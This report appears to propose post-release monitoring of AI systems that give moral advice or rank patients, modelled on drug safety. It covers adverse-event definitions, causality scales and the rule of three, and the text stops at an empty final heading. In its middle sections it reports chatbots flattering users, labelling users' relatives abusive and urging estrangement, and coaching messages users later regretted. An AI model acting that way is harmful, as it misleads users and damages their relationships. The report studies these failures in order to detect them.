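# Monitoring AI Systems That Make Moral Judgments After Release: Lessons from Drug Safety

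## How drugs are watched after approval, and which AI systems make moral judgments

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm once they are on sale. Regulators do it because the trials before approval are too small and too short to find every side effect. Since 2021, some medical researchers have argued that algorithms in hospitals need the same kind of monitoring. Their argument is also relevant to AI systems whose outputs express or determine what is right, fair, deserved or blameworthy. People ask chatbots moral questions, and institutions use algorithms to rank patients for scarce treatment. Developers can test such systems before release, but release exposes them to people and circumstances that no test included.

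### From laboratory to pharmacy

Researchers test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in three phases of trials in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, gives typical figures for each phase in *Step 3*. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates. In phase 2, they collect more safety data from up to several hundred patients over as long as two years. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It tests whether the drug works and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so six or seven in every hundred pass all three. The company then applies for approval with data from two large controlled trials, and FDA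 reviewers decide whether to grant it.

Regulators and manufacturers go on collecting evidence of harm for as long as the drug is on sale, and phase 4 studies, with several thousand patients, come after approval. (Regulators also approve some drugs early, on condition that the company completes further studies.)

Drugs are monitored after approval partly because trials are too small to reliably detect rare harms. Suppose a drug gives one patient in 10,000 a fatal liver injury, and all 3,000 participants in a large trial take it. The chance that none of them has the injury is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. If the drug were then approved, it would kill about a hundred of its first million patients. Trials also tend to leave out younger and older patients, people with several illnesses and people on other medicines, all of whom may take the drug later, as Balendran, Benchoufi and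 colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*.

### One suspicion, followed to its end

In the summer of 2023, Iceland's medicines agency alerted the European regulator to people who had thought about suicide or harmed themselves while taking semaglutide or liraglutide. These diabetes and weight-loss drugs are sold under names such as Ozempic, Wegovy and Saxenda. The inquiry that followed in Europe and the United States illustrates the basic terms of drug safety.

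Each case was an *adverse event*, a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A patient who has suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide has had an adverse event even if a bereavement fully explains the thoughts. A *spontaneous report* is an account of an adverse event that a doctor, patient or relative chooses to give a regulator or manufacturer outside any organised study. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2023) was examining about 150 reports of possible cases. It treated them as a *signal*, meaning information about a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm that justifies investigation. The agency added that a signal does not necessarily mean the medicine caused the harm.

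Regulators then looked for the harm themselves. FDA (2026) describes two large studies. The first pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, because single trials had too few cases to be conclusive, and found no increased risk. The second used *active surveillance*, which means searching records of use for harm without waiting for anyone to report it. FDA researchers used insurance claims to compare how often people harmed themselves in two groups, drawn from 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had newly started either one of the suspected drugs or a different kind of diabetes drug.

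*Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm*, from the FDA's drug safety network, the Sentinel Initiative, reports the rates. After adjustment for differences between the groups, there were 1.13 events per 1,000 person-years on the suspected drugs and 1.22 on the comparison drug. The hazard ratio, which compares the two risks over time, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.08. This is compatible with an increase of a few per cent but makes a large one unlikely. Suicidal thoughts seldom lead to an insurance claim, so the pooled trials are better evidence about them than claims data. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the three weight-loss products that had carried it since approval.

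The 150 reports could not have given this answer. By 2023 patients had used semaglutide and liraglutide for over 20 million patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking a medicine for one year). At roughly the rate Sentinel found, we would expect more than 20,000 episodes of self-harm over that much use even if the drugs had no effect. This figure is crude because the populations differ, but it is over a hundred times the number of reports. People report what they suspect, and a count of their reports is weak evidence of risk without a *denominator* (the number of people or uses exposed) and some idea of how many events went unreported.

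Some signals turn out to be real. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection in infants. Trials of several candidate vaccines had found five cases of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. By July 1999 the US reporting system held 15 cases. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), calculated from the doses given by June 1, 1999 that 14 to 16 infants would have had the condition by coincidence in the week after a dose. Among infants vaccinated before that date, the system held only 11 cases that began within a week of a dose. But the CDC knew that many cases were never reported, saw worrying early figures in hospital records from California and Minnesota,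 and recommended postponing vaccination. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that two larger investigations then found 20 to 30 times the expected risk in the two weeks after the first dose, or one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

### Thalidomide and the national schemes

Hardly any of this monitoring system existed in the 1950s, when thalidomide went on sale in Germany as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness. The drug spread to more than 50 countries. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* reports that it affected an estimated 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died. The United States escaped the disaster because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval of the drug because it lacked safety data.

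In 1961 two doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that about one in five women who had taken the drug during pregnancy had a baby with malformations. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual rate as 1.5%. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz worked out which weeks of pregnancy carried the greatest risk and compared the frequency of the defect with that expected in the general population. Jan Vandenbroucke writes in a 2003 article for the James Lind Library that people noticed because babies born without limbs were striking and had been almost unheard of. A drug that caused the same number of extra heart attacks might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

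Governments responded by making reporting systematic. A 1962 amendment to US law required companies to show that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. In 1963 the World Health Assembly asked countries to collect reports of serious reactions, especially after a medicine's release. Britain introduced its Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting a suspected reaction, in 1964, and ten countries began pooling their reports through the World Health Organization in 1968. By November 2023 the programme had 178 member countries, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and animal products, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

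### Advising systems and deciding systems

AI systems make moral judgments in two different roles. An *advising system* gives a person a moral verdict or advice, which the person may follow or ignore. A general-purpose chatbot acts as an advising system when someone asks it whether to report a colleague or stop speaking to a parent. Delphi, a research system trained to answer moral questions, is another example. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in language models, states that users increasingly rely on these models for moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by language models in everyday dilemmas.

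A *deciding system* is an AI or algorithm whose output largely settles how someone is treated. Transplant services use scoring formulas to order patients waiting for a liver. US health systems have used a risk score to choose which patients get extra help with their care, and Balendran and colleagues cite a 2019 study of racial bias in that score. Such systems make moral judgments even though nobody types a moral question into them. For example, ranking transplant patients by their risk of dying soon favours the sickest, while ranking them by expected years gained favours those whom the organ would help longest. Choosing between the two is a judgment about fairness. In practice, an advising system becomes a deciding system if staff accept every recommendation.

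In an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which means producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which requires that the outputs rest on morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May says. The distinction matters a good deal for deciding how far to trust a system, but less for monitoring, which tracks what happens to people. Drug regulators are in a similar position, since the precise mechanism of some widely prescribed drugs remains unknown, as Balendran and colleagues note.

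For monitoring, the more useful difference between systems that advise and systems that decide is who holds which records. The company behind a chatbot may have the conversation, but it rarely learns what the user did next or how it turned out. The user knows the outcome but may never suspect that the advice contributed to it. Harm from bad moral advice would also be harder to recognize, like the heart attacks rather than the missing limbs, because people often quarrel, separate and regret their decisions anyway. When a system makes decisions, the institution using it usually knows where the algorithm ranked each patient and what happened to them, so active surveillance is feasible. However, patients may not know that a score existed, in which case they cannot report harm from it.

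### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embi, then head of the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research organisation in Indianapolis, proposed monitoring algorithms in the way drugs are monitored. Embi had raised the idea at conferences, arguing that "we won't be able to anticipate everything that is going to happen", as Healthcare Innovation reported. A 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open* named the practice algorithmovigilance. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. Embi's main reason was that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people who use it, so a tool that helps in one hospital may do harm in another.

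In 2024, Balendran and colleagues proposed a counterpart for AI in healthcare to each of five drug safety practices.

| Practice | In drug safety | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies in larger and more varied populations; periodic safety reports | New tests on data from later dates, other institutions and other clinical settings; studies of the effect on staff and patients |
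| Case reporting | Reports from patients, carers, clinicians and manufacturers, with dose, batch number and circumstances | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, with its version, the data processing and the events before the error |
| Standard data | A shared medical dictionary and report format | Shared terms for data, models and evaluations |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug, or giving it again, to see whether the harm goes or returns | Reproducing the error, then removing parts of the system to find which one was responsible |
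| Informing users | Labels and leaflets that list side effects by seriousness and frequency | A document for each system listing known adverse events and performance by patient group; a public database |

They also list ways in which the comparison with drugs is weaker. An AI system's performance depends on the surrounding workflow and other software as well as on the patient, and developers can update the system far more easily than a company can reformulate a pill. A report about a chatbot is therefore hard to use unless it identifies the *model version*, meaning the exact combination of model, instructions and settings that produced the answer.

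The causality row needs the most care when applied to moral advice. Giving a patient a suspect drug a second time may be dangerous, whereas an investigator can put the same question to the same model version a thousand times without harming anyone. Repeating the question shows how often the model gives the advice, but not whether the advice led a particular person to do something harmful.

Both proposals concern healthcare, and the term has mostly stayed there. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* calls it established and applies it to a medical platform. Broader proposals say little about morals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI in general, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports about released systems. Research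 on moral judgment has concentrated on evaluating the models. Nobody appears to have published a scheme for monitoring AI moral judgments, so this report assembles one from this related work. The first large gap in the medical proposals is how to identify a wrong moral judgment, since a biopsy can often show that an algorithm misread a scan, but no such test exists for a verdict about what someone owes a brother.

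## What would count as an adverse event when people disagree about what is right

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a brother over their mother's care. The brother lives nearby but rarely visits, refuses to help pay for a carer, and shouted at the user on the phone. The chatbot calls the brother abusive and advises the user to cut contact. The user blocks the brother's number that evening, and a year later the two are still not speaking.

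Some real conversations resemble this invented one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found some in which it labelled users' partners "abusive" or "narcissistic" and told users to block them.

Everyone would count a liver injury as a harm, but people would disagree about the estrangement. Some would see a loss to the whole family, and others would see an escape from years of bad treatment. Anyone monitoring the chatbot would have to decide whether the estrangement is an adverse event before asking what caused it. At least six definitions of an adverse event are possible. Three compare the chatbot's answer with a standard: the developer's published rules, the model's verdicts on identical cases, or the law. The others are based on later damage, whether in the user's regret, in harm to people outside the conversation,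 or in the views of a whole population.

### Comparing the answer with a standard

The easiest definition to apply is that an adverse event is any answer that breaks the developer's published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, includes two examples close to the brother case. In one, a user is thinking of cutting off all their friends. The approved reply sympathises and asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel, while a reply that encourages the user to rely on the chatbot counts as a violation. In the other, a user asks whether to break up with someone, and the approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states more directly that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" about whether to break up.

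If ChatGPT had told the user to cut off the brother, it would probably have broken these rules. An outsider with the transcript could check this without knowing whether the brother was abusive. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for publishing the rules: they help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The rules served this purpose in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users or flatter them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own rules prohibited this.

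But the developer writes the rules and can change them. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a model may write an advert for a roommate that excludes parents but not one that excludes white people, and another company could choose a different rule. A revision could also change which answers count as adverse events, even if the answers themselves stayed the same. Rule changes already complicate measurement. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran 596 test prompts on six OpenAI models and used one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade the answers. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for the later GPT-5 Thinking, which was grading its own answers. Part of the rise was also to be expected because OpenAI had changed the rules since training the older models.

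Even the best of the six systems failed about one prompt in nine, and many failures would be trivial. One prompt tests whether a chatbot told to answer in a single haiku still writes only one when the user asks for three. A reporting system that treated every such failure as an adverse event would have little time for serious cases.

Breaking the rules is a defect in the product, which is different from a harm. A tablet with the wrong dose is defective even if nobody swallows it, and a correctly made tablet can still injure someone. Similarly, a chatbot could follow OpenAI's rules exactly, help the user weigh both sides, and still leave them in contact with a dangerous brother.

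Another definition counts it as an adverse event when a model gives different verdicts on morally identical cases. OpenAI requires its models to apply the same standards across similar situations, and gives the example of a geometry proof that must get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. An investigator could test a model on the quarrel in the same way, by changing the brother to a sister or by having the brother tell the story with the same facts. If the model calls the brother abusive but the sister just tired, or sides with whoever is typing, its verdicts contradict each other. At least one must be wrong, so the investigator can record an adverse event without deciding which.

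That is an advantage, but people also disagree about which cases are identical. Some families expect more of a daughter than of a son, or more of the eldest child, and for them changing the brother into a sister changes the case. A model that advised everyone to abandon every difficult relative would also pass the test. Users could rarely report an inconsistency, because each sees only the answer to their own version of the story. An investigator would have to run each version many times to find one, since a model can give different answers to the same words.

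A breach of a legal right is a third candidate, and legislatures and courts have already settled many of the arguments about what counts as one. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach by including breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights in its definition of a serious incident. The definition suits systems that make decisions. If a hospital's algorithm ranks a patient lower for a transplant because of race, the patient has a complaint that does not depend on any theory of fairness. The definition is much less useful for bad moral advice, most of which is legal. In the brother's case, adults generally have no legal right to a sibling's company, and the user needs nobody's permission to block a number. The brother might claim defamation, but the model gave its opinion only to the user, about the user's own story.

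### Looking for damage afterwards

Monitors could instead rely on the user's own judgment and count as an adverse event any choice that the user later regrets or disowns. Sharma and colleagues come close to this standard. They consider an interaction disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acting against their own values. Because the researchers could not observe users' values directly, they looked for signs such as regret. In about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately expressed regret, with typical comments such as "It wasn't me."

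Under this definition, the brother case becomes an adverse event if the user rereads the conversation and decides that the brother was exhausted rather than cruel, so no outside authority has to decide what siblings owe each other.

However, the users who are most fully persuaded do not feel regret. Sharma and colleagues also describe about 50 cases in which users adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, yet most went on believing. The researchers found no confirmed case of what they call value judgment distortion, in which a user adopts the AI's moral verdict against their own values, but they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who blocks a brother and regrets it months later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

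Regret can also follow good advice. People who leave a violent relative may grieve and doubt themselves for years. A user's later judgment is also not always better than their earlier one. They may have changed their mind only because their mother wanted her children reconciled and wore them down.

Even if the user never regrets the decision, it may harm other people. The brother has lost a sibling because of an accusation he had no chance to answer, and the mother may get less help. A definition that counts harm to someone outside the conversation would include both of them. Drug safety has always counted such harm, as when pregnant women took thalidomide and their children had malformations. This matters especially for moral advice, because the moral verdicts that Sharma and colleagues examined were most often about people in users' lives. But the brother may never find out that a chatbot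 was involved, and the user has no reason to report a result they are happy with.

Some losses are deserved. If the brother had been stealing from their mother, the estrangement would still be a loss to him, but many people would think the user was right. Drug safety deals with a similar difficulty by separating the harm from its justification. Hair loss during chemotherapy is an adverse event even when the patient and the doctor both think the treatment is worthwhile. A monitor could likewise record the brother's loss and leave the question of whether he deserved it for later. This definition is very wide, because advice to quit a job or refuse a loan nearly always leaves somebody worse off in some way. It would therefore need a threshold of seriousness.

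Under the last definition, an adverse event is a shift in the views of a whole population. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Friends and priests give conflicting advice about whether to cut contact with a brother, so their biases partly cancel out, but one model with a slight bias towards doing so would push millions of people the same way. Each estrangement might be defensible on its own while people's idea of what they owe an ageing parent gradually changed. Sharma and colleagues raise a related concern that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output expressed values that people alone would not have chosen.

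If chatbots made people more willing to leave cruel relatives, nobody could report the shift, because no single user would have experienced it. Attitudes to family also change for many other reasons, and as chatbots spread, fewer non-users will be left to serve as a comparison. Even if researchers measured the shift well, people would still disagree about whether it was progress or decline. A narrower definition of an adverse event would count only a loss of variety in people's judgments. If people who used to disagree about family quarrels all began to give the model's verdict, researchers could measure the change without deciding which verdict was correct.

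### Judging whether the product caused the event

Any definition based on damage leaves open whether the conversation caused it. Drug investigators face this problem with every report. They use *causality assessment*, a structured way of judging how likely it is that a product caused a particular adverse event. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) describes four things they examine: whether the timing fits, whether anything else could explain the event, whether the patient improves after stopping the drug (dechallenge), and whether the event returns when the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge). If a rash fades when the patient stops taking a drug and comes back with the next dose, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it.

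One of the two most common methods is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and its Uppsala Monitoring Centre. An expert considers the whole case and chooses one of six categories. The right-hand column below applies the categories to the brother's case.

| Category | What a drug case requires | What the brother case would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping, an objectively recognisable event and, if necessary, its return on restarting | Out of reach, because the quarrel is another explanation |
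| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, a reasonable response to stopping | The siblings were close until the conversation and made up once the user stopped consulting the chatbot |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event | The quarrel had been going on for months |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, with other plausible explanations | The user had nearly stopped speaking to the brother before asking |
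| Conditional or unclassified | More data needed or under examination | The company is still looking for the transcript |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement | The user has deleted the conversation and remembers little of it |

The other method, the Naranjo scale, replaces the expert's overall impression with ten questions that carry fixed points. An event scores two points if it began after the patient took the drug, two more if it returned when the patient took the drug again, and two more if it has no alternative cause. A plausible alternative cause subtracts one point. The other questions, such as those about dose and earlier reports, are worth one point each. A total of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible" and zero "doubtful". The brother case would get two points for timing,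 lose one because the quarrel could explain the break, and gain one if phone records confirmed that contact had ended. That total of two would make the link "possible".

That result is typical for drugs too. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), assessors applied the Naranjo scale to 723 reports from the FDA's database, and the average total was 2.51. They gave no points for timing in 99% of the reports because the treatment dates were missing. A chatbot company, by contrast, would know when the model gave its advice but rarely whether the user followed it.

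Stopping a drug and restarting it can help show whether it caused a reaction, but this test works poorly for moral advice. The Liverpool tool, a flowchart that researchers adapted from the Naranjo scale, makes an allowance for products given once, such as vaccines, because the patient cannot stop taking them. A model's judgment about a user's brother is similar, because the user cannot undo having heard it. A true rechallenge, or restart, would require the siblings to reconcile, have the same quarrel again and consult the same model.

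Experts using these methods also disagree with one another. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) gave 48 hospital cases to four experienced assessors. Two of the four rated each case with the WHO-UMC system and chose the same category in 34 of the 48. One assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, agreement among seven assessors using the Naranjo scale was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They chose "definite" in 12 of 560 judgments.

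Experts who agree can still be wrong. *Heterogeneity amongst GLP-1 RA cardiovascular outcome trials results* describes a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug from the same family as semaglutide. The trial enrolled 9,463 people with diabetes and cardiovascular disease and assigned half to weekly injections of the drug and half to a placebo. *Albiglutide and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that investigators who did not know which patients were receiving the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those five patients were on placebo.

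Five deaths in the albiglutide trial are too few to show whether the drug ever kills anyone, but they do show that a death can appear to be caused by a drug the patient never took. Ueda (2026), in *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to attribute a cause in a single patient. A report on one patient contains little or no information about what would have happened without the drug, which the trial could estimate because it had a placebo group. The same problem arises when a user falls out with family over the care of a parent after asking a chatbot for advice. Families had such disputes long before chatbots existed, and a panel reading the transcript could not see what would have happened if the user had never asked.

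### Running the conversation again

Unlike drug investigators, AI investigators can send the user's messages to other model versions and compare the answers. If the current version advises cutting contact in 30 of 100 runs and the previous version in 5 of 100, the update made this advice about six times as common. Investigators can then repeat the runs without the user's stored history, or without the instructions that a company added to the model, to see whether either contributed.

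Guo and Wolfe did something similar when they gave six models the same prompts. Their grader scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if the median was at least 6. Their prompts were short, however, while the relationship conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe ran from 15 exchanges to more than 200. Long conversations are much harder to rerun because each user message responds to what the original model had just written. If another version answers differently at the start, the user's later messages no longer make sense. The investigator can keep the old answers and rerun only the last one, or have another model play the user, in which case the result also depends on how well that model imitates a person in a family quarrel.

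A simple formula separates what the model does, which reruns can show, from its effect on the user, which they cannot:

extra risk of estrangement = (a − b) × (c − d)

In this formula, a and b are the shares of conversations in which the new and old versions advise cutting contact, and c and d are the chances that a user cuts contact if given that advice and if not. The formula assumes that the rest of the answer doesn't affect whether the user cuts contact. Reruns give a and b, which are 30% and 5% in the example. Suppose that 12% of users cut contact if they get the advice and 10% would do so without it. The update then causes five extra estrangements per 1,000 such conversations (0.25 × 0.02). If c and d are equal, it causes none, however often the model gives the advice.

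Transcripts cannot supply c and d, even with follow-up interviews. Users whom the model advised to cut contact may have described worse brothers, so they may have been more likely to cut contact anyway. To measure the advice's effect, researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not get it, preferably by assigning it at random. Even then, they could not tell which users cut contact because of the advice. With the figures above, those users would be about one in six of the people who got the advice and cut contact, assuming the advice never led anyone to stay in touch.

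### Whether a neutral definition is necessary

One objection to the whole project is that no definition of a moral adverse event is neutral. If monitors use the developer's published rules, the developer decides what is wrong. If they use the law, the legislature decides, and if they use regret, users decide in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that models often work on questions where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

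Definitions that sound modest can also favour one side. OpenAI wants its chatbot to guide people rather than decide for them, and Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values. Both positions prioritise individual choice. Someone who believes that children owe their parents and siblings loyalty whatever they feel might think the chatbot failed if it did not tell the user to call the brother and apologise. If a company or regulator then published its count of adverse events as safety data, it would be presenting one moral outlook as a medical finding.

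A partial reply is that a report records only a suspicion. The European regulator examined the semaglutide reports without accepting that the drug was responsible, and Ueda considers such reports useful for detecting signals but not enough to establish a cause. A report on the brother case would not have to settle whether he was abusive, because people who disagree about that can still agree that the model advised cutting contact and that contact ended. If such reports became much more common after an update, the developer would have good reason to investigate, even if its staff disagreed about every family.

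Drug regulators make value judgments too. Officials could not have determined by measurement how many stomach infections the RotaShield vaccine had to prevent to make up for one folded bowel. Even the choice of what to count can change the evidence, as Ueda shows for semaglutide's drug family. Concern about thyroid cancer began with rodent tumours that pointed to one type, which makes up 1 to 2% of human thyroid cancers. A 2011 study of spontaneous reports counted all thyroid cancers instead, and much of the later research did the same, although there was less biological reason to suspect the other types.

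This comparison is limited because everyone agrees that a tumour is bad. Regulators argue about how much harm a benefit is worth, whereas people looking at the brother case may disagree about whether the estrangement is a harm or a benefit. Monitors should therefore not add the six kinds of event into a single total. Developers can investigate broken rules and inconsistent verdicts as defects before anyone is hurt, and surveys can track shifts in a population's views. Reports are better suited to regret and to harm outside the conversation, provided each one includes the model version, what the model advised, what happened afterwards and who considers it a harm. If the user reports a conversation as helpful and the brother reports the same conversation as harmful, the database should keep both reports.

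## What tests before release can and cannot show

Developers run *pre-release tests* to look for broken rules and inconsistent verdicts before the public or a customer gets access to the system. For a chatbot, testers typically write a set of prompts, collect the answers and have people or another AI model (a *grader*) mark each answer pass or fail.

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations about family quarrels to check whether the system advises users to cut off a relative without asking about the relative's side. The grader finds no cases. The defect may still exist, but if the test conversations resemble real ones, the result limits how common it can be.

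### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a conversation shows the defect. If p is the same for every conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

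p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would finish without a failure. The true rate may also be far lower, or even zero. If one of the 3,000 conversations fails, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 630.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a short article in the *BMJ*, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley called "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" The article applies it to published series of keyhole operations on the gallbladder and appendix. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a large series or 12 in 100 for a small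 one. The article calls it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation based on one such series.

Testers can also use the rule to decide how many conversations they need. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, they need about 3/p, where p is the failure's rate per conversation. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort users' value judgments in roughly one in 2,100 conversations. To detect a failure this rare with 95% probability, testers would need about 6,300 conversations. A run of 3,000 would miss it about 24% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 20 conversations will probably show up within 60.

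The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 60 of the 3,000 conversations are about quarrels over caring for an ageing parent, and the test finds no failures among them, the failure rate for such quarrels could still be 1 in 20.

These calculations assume that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only half of them, the ceiling for 3,000 clean conversations doubles to 1 in 500. When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

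Readers of a developer's safety documents can't always do this arithmetic. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, on the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which OpenAI describes its tests of the model. For one internal test of how often the model makes things up, they said, "It doesn't even include the number of test items." OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revised version warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

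### Drug trials and test sets compared

A phase 3 drug trial has 300 to 3,000 patients, so if none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 for the smallest trials or 1 in 1,000 for the largest. Studies after approval can face similar limits. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an emergency painkiller that researchers suspected of harming the liver. They planned to enroll 1,250 patients, the number they could recruit in two years. If none of those patients had a liver event, the study could rule out only rates above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 events, so they added a comparison group to judge whether the drug was responsible.

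According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also tell companies in their guidance to use the rule of three, not the rate of spontaneous reports, when stating the frequency of side effects that first appear after approval. If none of 3,000 trial patients had a reaction that affects one person in 100,000, the rule would give its frequency as up to 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the true frequency.

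AI testers can collect far more data than this because they don't need patients, but their tests are still tiny compared with use. Test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in public use answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If a million people asked a chatbot about a family quarrel and it gave bad advice 1 time in 1,000, about a thousand people would receive bad advice.

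Moral test sets, like drug trials, leave some people out. Delphi was trained on 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same overview reports that models' moral verdicts match human ones well in some languages and poorly in others. Good test results in English are therefore weak evidence of how a model will judge a case described in Tagalog.

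Tests before release can miss poor performance on hard cases. It is easiest to mark an answer as right or wrong when nearly everyone agrees on the verdict, and models do best on those questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of ten language models with 51,776 verdicts from members of an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The comparison covered 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, and each model gave as many verdicts on each dilemma as the members had given. Models and people agreed closely when the members were nearly unanimous. When the members split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. The models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

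Russo and colleagues also had to make sure that the models were not simply remembering the forum, which is part of their training data. They had a model rewrite each post without the forum's characteristic language, then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether the rewritten post came from the forum. Only 7.2% of the posts went unrecognized all three times. Testers who take dilemmas straight from the internet may be measuring recall.

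### Some prompts are more dangerous than others

The rule of three treats every conversation as equally likely to fail, but the probability of failure varies enormously from prompt to prompt. One user's account of a brother may lead to bad advice half the time, and another's once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this probability of failure a prompt's elicitation probability. A single pass or fail result can't measure it, because a prompt that passes once may still fail on one attempt in fifty.

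They use this to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test set. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and select the ten highest. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, the points lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the much larger number that users will send.

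Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all their set-ups for that kind of forecast, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time.

This is an improvement on counting failures, and developers could try it on moral advice if they had a grader that reliably recognised bad advice. But the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Research on moral judgments gives strong reasons to doubt this, because a model's verdict can depend on who tells the story and how the tester asks for an answer.

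### The same quarrel told in another voice

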